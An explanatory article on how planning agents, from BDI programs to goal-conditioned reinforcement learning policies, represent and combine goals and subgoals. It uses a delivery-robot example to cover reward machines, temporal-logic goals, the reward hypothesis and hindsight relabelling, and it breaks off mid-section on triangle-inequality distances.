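# How learned planning agents represent and combine goals and subgoals

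## Goals, policies, plans and intentions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. A planning agent chooses its actions by working out where they would lead. Some planning agents follow procedures that programmers wrote by hand. Others use a neural network that learned to behave usefully through training, without anyone writing down how. Both kinds pursue goals, and usually subgoals too. A goal is a description of the course of events the agent is working to bring about, and a subgoal is a nearer goal that helps it reach a further one. A programmer can point to the line of code that holds a hand-written agent's goal, but it is often unclear what holds a trained agent's goal or how the agent combines several.

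The example throughout is a delivery robot that moves on a grid of offices and corridors. It must fetch a key, open a storeroom, and carry a parcel from there to a desk. Meanwhile, it must keep its battery above 20 percent, which it can recharge at a dock, and patrol one corridor every hour. The delivery ends once the parcel is on the desk, but the battery rule never ends, and the patrol is an activity with no end state.

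### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error against a numerical score. Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) writes as a tuple of five parts:

⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩

S is the set of states. For the robot, a state specifies its square, its battery charge, whether it holds the key or the parcel, whether the storeroom is open, and the minutes since the last patrol. A is the set of actions: step in one of four directions, pick up, put down, unlock, and charge. The transition function p gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, so it can include the chance that a wheel slips. The reward function r assigns a number to taking an action in a state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later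 rewards.

The Markov property requires the state to contain everything from the past that is still relevant to what happens next. If the designer left out the time since the last patrol, a rule based only on the state could not depend on whether a patrol was due.

A policy, written π, is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. Its value function gives the total discounted reward to expect from a state onwards if the agent keeps to that policy:

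Vπ(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from s₀ = s

Here E is the average over all random outcomes. The aim of training is to find a policy whose value is as high as possible. V is usually impossible to compute exactly, so the agent learns an estimate of it, and "value function" often means this estimate.

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) illustrates the effect of the discount factor γ. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent favors the shorter route. An agent with γ = 1 − 1/T behaves roughly as if it had T steps left. If the patrol robot takes one step a second, an hour is 3,600 steps. At a γ of 0.99, a reward that far away counts for practically nothing, so training would give no weight to saving charge for the patrol until the hour was nearly up. For the robot to look a full hour ahead,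 γ must be about 0.9997.

Suppose now that the designer rewards only the finished delivery, with a single 1. Value still spreads backwards from the desk. After each step, a common learning rule corrects the estimate for the state s that the agent has just left, using the reward r and the estimate for the state s′ that it has reached:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

η sets the size of the correction. States next to the desk gain value first, then states in which the robot holds the parcel, then those in which the storeroom is open, and finally those in which the robot holds the key. If the best route takes 40 steps from the start and 30 from the moment the robot has the key, the values of those two states settle near 0.67 and 0.74 with a discount factor of 0.99. The robot will then head for the key, although nobody named it as a subgoal. A subgoal can therefore shape behaviour without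 being stored separately anywhere in the agent.

The formulas assume that the agent sees the whole state. A robot with one forward-facing camera does not, and as Murphy notes, an image of a door could come from many different places. Such an agent keeps an internal state, a running summary of what it has observed and done, and its policy uses that summary to choose actions.

An agent's goal is distinct from its reward, though people often describe the goal as getting the most reward. Reward is part of training, and a trained policy can act without it. Whatever steers the policy then must be in the agent or in its input. One common design is a goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s, g), which takes a description g of the desired state as a second input. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 exactly when the state matches g. The same network can then be used for many goals.

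### Planning with and without a world model

Planning means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the outcomes of possible courses of action. The simplest way is to use a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Suppose the robot has 26 percent charge. If its model predicts that going straight to the desk would leave it with 18 percent, while stopping at the dock would keep it above 20, it could turn towards the dock. MuZero, a game-playing system, plans this way, searching a tree of possible moves inside a learned model of the game before it makes each move.

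*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) distinguishes model-based methods, which learn such a model and use it to derive a controller, from model-free methods, which learn a controller directly. A model-free robot with 26 percent charge might also turn towards the dock, because that turn led to more reward during training. An observer would see the same behaviour in both robots.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model-free network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, learns to plan. On their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. It can make the predictions by any means, whereas earlier definitions required an explicit world model and so nearly ruled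 out planning by model-free agents. The term "model-free" describes how engineers built and trained an agent, and leaves open what the trained network computes.

### Three kinds of agent

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that explicitly records what it takes to be true, what it would like to bring about, and what it has settled on doing. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that an intention is a distinct state of mind that no combination of desires and beliefs can replace. In his example, he wants to play basketball today and also to finish a paper today, but knows he cannot do both. It is not irrational to want both, but it would be irrational to intend both, because intentions serve to coordinate what a person does over time, and a plan that contained both could not succeed.

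Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this into a design for a machine with limited time to compute. An intention gives the agent a problem to solve. Once the robot intends to deliver the parcel, it has to work out how to get into the storeroom, but it need not weigh up everything else it could be doing. Existing intentions also filter options, so the agent normally discards those that conflict with them before spending time on them. Plans can be partial at first, with the end fixed and the means still open, and Bratman (1987) made such plans central to his theory of intention. The design separates the plans an agent has adopted, which resist reconsideration but can be revoked, from its plan library, the recipes it could use.

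A BDI program runs one loop over and over. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the steps, which for the delivery robot would go as follows:

1. Sensing. The robot's instruments report a charge of 24 percent and a locked storeroom door.
2. Belief revision. A function merges the reports with the stored beliefs and removes contradictions, such as an old entry for an open door.
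3. Option generation. From its beliefs and its current intentions the program draws up a list of desires: deliver the parcel, recharge, patrol.
4. Filtering. The program keeps the desires that look achievable and fit together, and these become intentions.
5. Acting. The program carries out the next step of a plan that serves an intention.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, wrote the loop as a short interpreter that works on a queue of incoming events and three data structures, for beliefs, desires and intentions. At the end of each pass, it deletes desires and intentions that have succeeded or become impossible. In their practical version, each plan in the library has a triggering event, conditions under which it applies, and a body of actions and subgoals. An intention is a stack of these plans. Halfway through its errand, the robot might have "deliver the parcel" at the bottom of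 the stack, "open the storeroom" above it, and "fetch the key" on top. Programmers usually write all the plans in advance, and the basic loop does not learn from experience.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning need not contain any of these records. It is typically a neural network that passes an observation through layers of arithmetic to produce a probability for each action. The network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for each input, and they change from moment to moment.

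A language-model agent is built around a network trained to continue text. In a repeating loop, the model reads the task and the latest observations and writes an action or a tool call, which software executes before adding the result to the text. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy. Agiollo and Omicini point out that several such agents hold their picture of the world as text, which one could map onto the beliefs of a BDI agent. Similarly, a task description or a to-do list looks much like a set of intentions. But a BDI interpreter contains code that executes whatever is in the intention structure, while a language model may write "charge first" and then call the tool that starts the delivery instead.

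### Where a goal can sit

Rao and Georgeff granted that a system which people specify in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not have a separate data structure for each. The same caution applies to a trained robot. "It intends to deliver the parcel" may be a good description of what the robot does, and still give no clue to what inside it, if anything, corresponds to the intention. There are five main candidates, and a single agent may use several of them:

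- A BDI robot has an entry such as "parcel on desk" in a data structure.
- A goal-conditioned policy receives the goal as an input, for instance the coordinates of the desk alongside the camera image.
- A robot that trained on deliveries to one desk only may have the destination built into its weights, with no separate statement of it.
- A pattern in the activations may stand for "key next" while the robot is looking for the key, and disappear once it has it.
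- The text that a language-model agent reads may contain the sentence "keep the battery above 20 percent".

People can read a data structure or a sentence, but weights and activations are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Researchers search the activations mainly with probes and interventions.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from a network's activations. To find out whether the robot's network encodes its next target, a researcher would record the activations over many runs, label each moment with the object the robot went to next, and train the probe to predict the label. A linear probe computes a score for each possible answer by multiplying every activation by a learned weight and adding up the products. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might compute the answer itself. As a further check, Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes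 on the raw observation instead of the activations. If the probe on the activations does far better, the network has probably already computed the fact.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activations directly and watching what the agent does. For example, they could change the robot's activations to encode "dock" instead of "key" while leaving the camera image the same. If the robot then drives to the dock, the pattern helps cause its behaviour. Bush and colleagues steered their Sokoban agent by intervening on its internal plans.

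A goal that nobody can locate is hard to check and change. Suppose the robot's owner wants to raise the battery limit from 20 to 30 percent. In a well-built BDI program, the owner can edit one number, and an engineer can search the plan library for plans that would ignore it. In a language-model agent, the owner can edit one sentence, then test whether the model follows it. In a model-free policy that learned the limit from rewards, the figure 20 may not appear anywhere. The owner would have to change the reward, retrain the policy and test the result, and the tests would cover only the situations that somebody thought to try.

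Rao and Georgeff kept beliefs, desires and intentions as identifiable structures partly for this reason, expecting that it would make systems easier to build, maintain and verify. They report that changing tactics in an air-combat simulator took two months when FORTRAN rules modelled the pilots' reasoning, and less than a day after BDI plans replaced those rules. This is the builders' own account of a single application. Both programs used explicit rules, but even so, how a program represented its goals and plans seems to have made a large difference to how quickly people could change them.

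## Goals as states to reach and goals as activities to perform

The delivery is the only one of the delivery robot's three duties that can be described by its final state. The battery rule applies at every moment, and a patrol may leave the building looking exactly as it did before.

### Four kinds of goal

In *Goals in Agent Systems* (2008), van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff sorted the goals that agent programmers commonly use. Declarative goals concern states of the world, and procedural goals concern actions. There are three declarative types:

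- An achievement goal is to bring about a condition, such as the parcel being on the desk.
- A query goal is to find something out, such as whether the storeroom is locked.
- A maintenance goal is to keep a condition true over time, such as a charge above 20 percent.

The procedural type is the perform goal, which is to carry out an activity, such as a patrol.

One definition covers all four. A goal represents "preferred progressions" of a system, which are the ways events could unfold that the agent prefers and has chosen to work towards. A progression contains both states and the steps between them, so a goal can be an activity, such as patrolling, or a state to reach, such as a parcel being on a desk. The definition includes the agent's effort, which distinguishes a goal from a specification that engineers use to check a program. Such a specification also picks out acceptable runs, but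 no agent need be pursuing it.

Since a goal picks out a set of possible runs, a logic that describes runs can express it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) does this with a few operators on top of "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬):

- F p, "eventually p", is true if p holds now or at some later moment.
- G p, "always p", is true if p holds now and at every later moment.
- p U q, "p until q", is true if q holds at some moment and p holds at every moment before it.

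The robot's duties then look like this, with B p for "the robot believes p" and done(a) for "the robot has just finished action a":

| Duty | Type | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key, then open the storeroom | Achievement, in order | F(has key ∧ F storeroom open) |
| Find out whether the storeroom is locked | Query | F(B locked ∨ B ¬locked) |
| Get the parcel onto the desk | Achievement | F parcel on desk |
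| After picking up the parcel, hold it until the desk | Maintenance with an end | holding parcel U at desk |
| Keep the charge above 20 percent | Maintenance | G charge above 20 |
| Patrol the corridor once | Perform | F done(patrol) |
| Keep patrolling | Perform, repeated | G F done(patrol) |

The formulas specify details that English leaves vague. "Eventually the parcel is on the desk" is true even if somebody takes the parcel away a second later. If it has to stay there, the formula is F G parcel on desk. G F done(patrol) requires only that the patrols never stop for good, so a robot that patrols once a year would satisfy it. If each step lasts one second, the designer can require hourly patrols by using another operator, X ("at the next step"), to specify that at every moment a patrol finishes within the next 3,600 steps.

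The battery rule also has a weaker version, which van Riemsdijk and colleagues call a reactive maintenance goal. The agent waits until the condition fails and then restores it. This is written G(¬p → F p), or "whenever p is false, p eventually becomes true again", and is logically equivalent to G F p. A robot that ran down to 5 percent every afternoon and then recharged would satisfy this goal but break the strict rule, G p, every day. Programmers often settle for the reactive version because it is much easier to build. To keep p true throughout, the agent must look ahead and sometimes refrain from an action. *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) gives the example of a Mars rover that must always have enough charge to drive back to its base. The paper's method estimates the resources that the rover's current tasks will use,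 so that the rover can suspend a task before that task breaks the rule.

The types also differ in when an agent should drop a goal. In the scheme of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, a goal is either active or suspended until the agent drops it. The agent drops an achievement goal when the target condition holds or has become unattainable, and a perform goal when a plan for it finishes without an error. It never drops a reactive maintenance goal, which becomes active when the maintained condition fails and is suspended again once the agent has restored that condition.

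### Storing the outcome together with the procedure

Many early BDI systems stored only procedures. A goal was an event that set off a plan, and the program kept no separate record of what the plan was for. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues (2002), in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, proposed storing both, in the construct

Goal(s, P, f)

which means "achieve s using the plans P, and fail if f becomes true". Both s and f are conditions that the agent can check against its beliefs. P is a set of plans, each with a condition for when it applies. The agent executes the construct as follows:

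1. If s or f is already true, it stops without acting.
2. Otherwise it picks an applicable plan from P and runs it, checking s and f all the while.
3. If s becomes true, the goal has succeeded, and if f becomes true, it has failed. Either way, the agent abandons the rest of the plan.
4. If the plan finishes or breaks down with both conditions still false, the agent returns to step 2.

Their example is a hungry cat that knows there is food on a table. It plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table. Once it is on the chair, a person moves the chair out of reach of the table. The cat makes a new plan to go over a shelf, where it happens to find food. It eats there and forgets about the table. Here s is being where food is, P is the cat's ways of finding and reaching food, and f is the absence of food. If the person had moved the food instead of the chair, the cat would have carried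 out its first plan perfectly but failed to reach its goal, because the table would have been empty.

An agent that stores only "jump to the chair, jump to the table" has no goal state to compare with the world. It would walk past the food on the shelf and consider itself finished at the empty table. Similarly, if the delivery robot had only a list of movements, it would still go to the storeroom after a colleague had already carried the parcel to the desk, and it would have no reason to give up if the parcel had been destroyed. It also could not tell that a second order, to take the same parcel to another desk, conflicts with the first, because the two lists of movements do not show that the parcel would have to end up in two places.

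There are still good reasons to store procedures. Winikoff and colleagues point out that BDI platforms adopted them for fast-changing surroundings, where an agent that works out every plan from scratch may finish too late. A stored procedure also gives some assurance that the agent can act on the goal. An agent can state the goal that the rain should stop, but it has no plan for that, so a system that requires a plan with every goal will keep the agent from adopting it. A patrol is defined by its procedure, so the robot would not be patrolling if it reached the far end by another corridor.

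A programmer can get much of the benefit of declarative goals without a new construct. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge (2006), in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, start from a one-line plan in the BDI language AgentSpeak, in which a robot with the goal of being at a location goes there if its battery charge is above 0.2. Their pattern adds a test at the end of the plan, so that the plan fails if the robot is not where it should be. It also adds a plan that does nothing if the robot is already there, and another that drops the goal as soon as the robot believes it has arrived. The result behaves like a declarative goal, although every part of it is a procedure. The battery condition is not a maintenance goal, because the program checks it only when selecting the plan. A robot that sets off with 21 percent charge may drop below 20 percent on the way.

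### What a trained policy gets instead

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning agent's goal as a pair consisting of a compact code, which the policy receives along with the observation, and a function that measures whether, or how far, the agent has achieved the goal. In terms of Goal(s, P, f), the function corresponds to s and the trained policy to P. Nothing in the pair corresponds to f, so the agent has no built-in way to notice that its goal has become impossible.

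The simplest code is the target state of a goal-conditioned policy, or some features of that state, such as the parcel's target coordinates. The measuring function is then the reward of 1 for a match, which can allow a small distance from the target. This is an achievement goal in numerical form. It does not suit the patrol, because the robot may be in the same square before and after patrolling.

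A general reward function is more flexible because it can score every step. For example, it can express the battery rule as a penalty for each step at or below 20 percent charge. If one policy serves several reward functions, its input must indicate which one applies. Colas and colleagues describe codes that select one objective from a list and codes that weight several objectives, such as 0.7 for deliveries and 0.3 for saving energy.

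A learned skill code names a behaviour. In one common method, the agent receives a random code, say a number from 1 to 8, at the start of each training run and earns reward if a second network can identify the code from the agent's behaviour. Over time the codes come to stand for recognizably different behaviours. Code 3 might make the robot circle the lobby, though nobody chose that meaning. Such a code is close to a perform goal, which in BDI programs, as van Riemsdijk and colleagues note, is usually just a name for looking up a plan. If someone uses code 3 to get the lobby inspected, the code, like a bare procedure, provides no way to check that the inspection happened. An option adds a learned rule for when to stop, but stopping doesn't show that the agent succeeded.

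An instruction in words can express any of these types. For example, "Open the yellow door after you open a purple door", from the survey by Colas and colleagues, specifies an order as well as an outcome. The measuring function is the difficult part, because a person or a program has to decide whether a run satisfied the instruction. Some researchers train a classifier to do this, but it can be wrong.

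### An automaton as the memory of a task

Suppose a robot works in a corridor of ten squares, with the dock at square 0 and the far end at square 9. Its task is to patrol to the far end and then return to the dock, written F(far end ∧ F dock). The state records only the robot's square, not the time since the last patrol. At square 5, the robot should move toward square 9 on its way out and toward square 0 on its way back, but a policy that depends only on the square must treat both visits alike. The reward has the same problem, because arriving at the dock should earn 1 after a patrol and 0 before one, but the square is the same in both cases.

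A small automaton supplies what is missing. It has three states and changes state when certain events occur:

| Automaton state | Robot reaches the far end | Robot reaches the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet patrolled | Change to "patrolled" | No change, reward 0 |
| Patrolled | No change | Change to "finished", reward 1 |
| Finished | No change | No change, reward 0 |

An automaton that gives out rewards in this way is called a reward machine. *FORM* (2025) describes the automaton's current state as an external memory for the learning agent. The policy now receives both the robot's square and the automaton's state. At square 5 with "not yet patrolled", the reward is 13 steps away, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the value is about 0.88. At square 5 with "patrolled", the reward is 5 steps away and the value is about 0.95. The best action also differs between the two cases. The task is a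 Markov decision process again, with 30 combined states instead of 10, and the usual learning rule works without change. According to *DeepDFA* (2026), researchers working on such tasks have mostly looked for ways to build a suitable state and left the learning algorithms alone.

A reward machine can also give rewards before the whole task is finished. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), an agent in a simulated office receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three subtasks, provided it does them in the right order.

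A finite automaton needs one state for each count, so it can count parcels only up to a number fixed in advance. It cannot handle "bring back as many crates as you took out" when the number has no upper bound. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) allows such counting by replacing the automaton with a richer monitoring language. An ordinary reward machine also attaches one fixed number to each change of state, so it cannot represent a reward that varies at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) presents a version that can represent such rewards.

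### Can a reward express every goal?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. If it is right, a reward function could replace every entry in the taxonomy, which is then just a convenience for programmers.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest state and action. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. They proved that each way can specify tasks that no Markov reward captures. One such task is to "always move the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do.

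Their simplest case of this kind has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state. For example, the robot could pass dock 1 and then dock 2, and have to charge at exactly one of them. The state records only which dock the robot is at. Let c₁ and c₂ be the rewards for charging at each dock and n₁ and n₂ the rewards for not charging, with any discount already included. The two acceptable policies earn c₁ + n₂ and n₁ + c₂. The two unacceptable ones, charging twice and not charging at all, earn c₁ + c₂ and n₁ + n₂. Each acceptable policy would have to earn more than each unacceptable one. This is impossible whatever rewards the designer chooses, because the acceptable policies' earnings and the unacceptable policies' earnings both add up to c₁ + c₂ + n₁ + n₂.

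Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions, and under nearly all conditions they found some sets that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for finding a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or determining that none exists. However, some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

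The standard reply is to enlarge the state. If the state also records whether the robot charged at dock 1, the designer can give a reward of 1 at dock 2 for doing the opposite of what it did at dock 1. This removes the puzzle, as the automaton did for the corridor. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines how generally this approach works. It treats a goal as a preference between possible histories, or between gambles over histories. If the preference obeys the four classical axioms of expected utility theory, some utility u always represents it, and the designer can reward the agent at each step by the amount that step raises u. In general this reward depends on the entire history, so the agent may need a complete memory to compute it.

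To be expressed by a Markov reward, the preference must also obey a fifth axiom. Roughly, adding the same experience before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them but must not reverse which one is preferred. The two-dock example violates this axiom because having charged at dock 1 reverses which action is better at dock 2. Adding memory fixes violations of the fifth axiom but not of the classical four.

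Goals that limit an average can violate the classical axioms. Suppose the robot works for a single day and should deliver as many parcels as possible on average, while keeping the chance of scratching a door at or below 10 percent. A fast route delivers 10 parcels but has a 20 percent chance of a scratch, which breaks the limit. A slow route delivers 6 and never scratches a door. Tossing a fair coin once to choose the route gives 8 parcels on average and a 10 percent chance of a scratch, so it is the best of the three options. But the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the expected rewards of the two routes, so it can't exceed both. No reward on histories can therefore rank the coin toss above both routes, however much the robot remembers. Bowling and colleagues use a more abstract example to show that constrained problems can violate these axioms. Whether this refutes the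 reward hypothesis depends on whether such a preference counts as a rational goal.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines and linear temporal logic (LTL) can produce a ranking like the one for the two docks, which Markov rewards cannot, but that Markov rewards can also produce some rankings that LTL cannot. A run either satisfies an LTL formula or does not, so the formula F parcel on desk does not rank a delivery in 30 steps above one in 40, while a discounted reward does. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a dozen or so goal languages by what they can express and how convenient they are for computing. Convenience explains much of the popularity of Markov rewards, because many efficient algorithms for planning and learning assume them.

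### Policies trained to follow formulas

Recent systems combine an explicit formula with a learned policy. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) trained a policy, StructLTL, to carry out LTL tasks that were not in its training. Standard software converts the formula into an automaton. The system then searches the automaton for paths that would satisfy the formula and rewrites each path as a list of steps. Each step pairs a condition to bring about with a condition to avoid, which would ruin the task or undo progress. These conditions correspond roughly to s and f in Goal(s, P, f). The policy network receives the observation and the whole list, so later steps can influence how it carries out the current one. If there are several paths, the system uses a learned value function to pick the one most likely to succeed.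 It updates the list each time the automaton changes state.

The researchers trained StructLTL on randomly generated lists of steps, with a reward of +1 for completing every step in order and −1 for running into a condition it was supposed to avoid. They tested it in simulations of a walled plane with coloured zones and a warehouse with crates and vases. Over 18 tasks with a definite end, its average success rate ranged from 80 to 99 percent, exceeding 90 percent on 15 of them. One task was to pick up a crate and carry it to a certain region without putting it down on the way. StructLTL succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for DeepLTL, an earlier system that also takes later steps into account.

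A rival design, GenZ-LTL, from *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), gives the policy only the current subgoal. This makes learning simpler, but the agent can fail when how it completes one subgoal affects the next. In the zone simulation, all green zones vanish once the agent enters a purple one, so an agent that has to visit yellow and then green must avoid purple zones. On the three tasks that most needed such foresight, Jackermeier and colleagues measured success rates of 92 to 94 percent for StructLTL and 49 to 65 percent for GenZ-LTL. On the other five tasks in that simulation, the two had about equal success rates, and GenZ-LTL needed fewer steps, helped by a hand-designed simplification of what the agent observes.

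StructLTL also handled combinations of conditions that it had not seen in training. After training in the warehouse on conditions that joined at most two facts, such as "carrying a crate and in region A", it had success rates of 77 to 97 percent on six tasks that joined three. DeepLTL's ranged from 4 to 78 percent. In another test, StructLTL trained on sequences of at most two steps and kept a high success rate on sequences of up to 12.

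Results were more mixed on tasks without an end. The researchers counted how many times each agent completed the required cycle in 1,000 steps, and StructLTL completed the most cycles on most tasks but not all. On one task, it averaged 3.1 cycles, while GenZ-LTL averaged 4.4.

All these systems rely on a labelling function that correctly identifies which basic facts hold in each state, such as "carrying a crate". A simulator can provide one without extra work, but the delivery robot would have to work out from its camera whether it is holding the parcel. If the function wrongly labelled the robot as holding the parcel even once, the automaton could move on to the next step, and the policy would then send the robot to the desk without it.

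## Training one policy to reach many goal states

StructLTL gives its policy a list of conditions to work through. Most research on goal-reaching starts with a simpler input, a single target g, such as the square where the robot should end up. A single target covers only achievement goals, but one goal-conditioned policy could learn to reach every square in the building. However, the robot gets no reward until it arrives, so an untrained robot that wanders at random may never find a distant desk and would then have no reward to learn from.

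### Values as distances

The value function takes the goal as a second input too, so V(s) becomes V(s, g). Suppose the robot earns 1 for standing on square g, the run ends there, and every other reward is 0. Then V(g, g) is 1, and the best value on any other square is γ times the highest value among the squares the robot can step to. If the shortest route from s to g takes d steps, working backwards from g gives

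V*(s, g) = γ^d

where the star marks the value under the best possible policy. A value function trained on this reward is therefore a learned distance, and d = log V* / log γ recovers the number of steps.

Suppose the robot is at a junction, with the dock 10 steps to the west and the desk 30 steps to the east. With γ at 0.99, the two neighbouring squares have these values:

| Next square | Steps to dock | Value for g = dock | Steps to desk | Value for g = desk |
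|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 9 | 0.914 | 31 | 0.732 |
| East | 11 | 0.895 | 29 | 0.747 |

The robot steps to whichever square has the higher value for its current goal.

Many papers instead use a reward of −1 for every step before arrival. The best value is then −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), or about −9.6 for the dock and −26 for the desk. If nothing in the building happens by chance, these values rank the squares in the same order.

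When chance affects the outcome, the value is a less literal measure of distance. If a lift would take the robot to its goal in 10 steps but breaks down permanently half the time, the value is 0.5 × 0.904, or about 0.45, which is the same as for a safe route of 79 steps.

A model-free robot cannot look up which square an action leads to, so it learns an action value Q(s, a, g) and picks the action with the highest Q. Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible to reach goal g.

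### One network for all goals

If an agent learns a separate value function for each goal, what it learns about one goal does not help it reach another. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single network to estimate values for all combinations of states and goals. One part of the network, φ, turns the state into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Another part, ψ, does the same for the goal. A simple formula combines the two embeddings into a value.

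The researchers first arranged known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They found embeddings for the rows and columns whose products approximately reproduced the table, then trained φ to output the state embeddings and ψ to output the goal embeddings. This was about ten times faster than training the whole network at once. In another version, the value was γ^‖φ(s) − ψ(g)‖, so the straight-line distance between the two embeddings represented the number of steps from the state to the goal.

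To test whether the network could handle new goals, Schaul and colleagues used a grid of four rooms and trained only on goals in three of them. For goals in the fourth room, the resulting policy scored 24 on a scale where random movement scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. Even this modest transfer relied on the network using the same features for goals and states, and on its training having included the fourth room's squares as states.

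### Turning a failed run into a successful one

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addressed the problem of rare rewards, which *Universal Value Function Approximators* had not solved, by changing the goals of recorded runs. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it.

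Suppose the delivery robot sets out from square (0, 0) for a desk at (6, 4), but the run ends after three steps at (2, 1). The training program stores every step with its original goal. It then stores a second copy with (2, 1) as the goal and recalculates the rewards:

| Move | Reward if the goal is (6, 4) | Reward if the goal is (2, 1) | Best value before the move, for goal (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
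| (0, 0) east to (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| (1, 0) east to (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| (2, 0) north to (2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |

The original run contains no reward, while the relabelled copy is a successful example of reaching (2, 1). The usual updates then spread value back from the last move to the first. If the network generalizes to nearby goals, the robot's next attempts can go further and so provide more distant goals for relabelling. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this progression an implicit curriculum.

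Relabelling works because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not where each action takes it. Stepping east from (0, 0) leads to (1, 0) whatever the goal is. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions that a different policy chose. The program also needs to compute which goal a state satisfies, which is easy for positions but not for instructions in words.

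Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a row of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a particular pattern. DQN, a standard algorithm, could solve the task with up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible patterns. With relabelling, it easily handled 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵. In experiments with a robot arm, relabelling worked better with a reward based only on success than with one that rose as the object approached its target.

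Relabelling can only supply goals that the agent happens to reach. When a robot arm had to lift a box to a point in the air, training at first produced no working policy unless half the runs started with the box already in the gripper. Training later worked without these starts if some of the goals were on the table.

### Scoring pairs of present and future states

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, showed that relabelling can serve as a complete learning algorithm, without any rewards. Their method trains a classifier to tell states that followed an action from states picked at random:

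1. Take a state s and an action a from a recorded run.
2. Pick a later state from the same run as a positive example. The program chooses the gap at random, with shorter gaps more likely, at a rate set by γ.
3. Pick a state from anywhere in the data as a negative example.
4. Adjust the embeddings so that the score f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)·ψ(g) is high when g is the positive example and low when it is the negative one.

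The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the score approaches

f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

Here p(g | s, a) is the chance that a later state, picked as in step 2, is g, and p(g) is how common g is in the data overall. Suppose the dock makes up 0.5 percent of all recorded states, 4 percent of the later states after a left turn at the junction, and 1 percent after a right turn. The ratios are 8 and 2, so the scores are about 2.1 and 0.7, and the robot should turn left. Since p(g) is the same for both turns, it doesn't affect the choice. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that p(g | s, a) is exactly the Q-function for a reward based on the chance of being at g at the next step.

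This value counts all the time the robot spends at the goal, not just its arrival. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance that corrects for this by dividing by the value of already being at the goal. If nothing in the building happens by chance, the result for the best policy is again γ^d, and its negative logarithm is proportional to the number of steps. Some current systems put a distance directly into the score. For example, the score in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the negative straight-line distance between φ(s, a) and ψ(g).

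Contrastive learning is limited because it estimates what happened under the policies that collected the data, and those policies may be far from the best. If some runs go from the dock to the junction and others from the junction to the desk, but none covers the whole route, the desk never appears as a positive example for the dock, so its score from there stays low. Q-learning can combine the two halves, which researchers call stitching, because its updates pass value from the desk back to the junction and then to the dock. However, as Myers and colleagues note, these updates build estimates on other estimates, so errors can accumulate over long routes.

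### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

Another way to stitch runs together is to build a fact about distances into the network. The shortest route from s to g cannot be longer than the shortest route that goes through some waypoint w:

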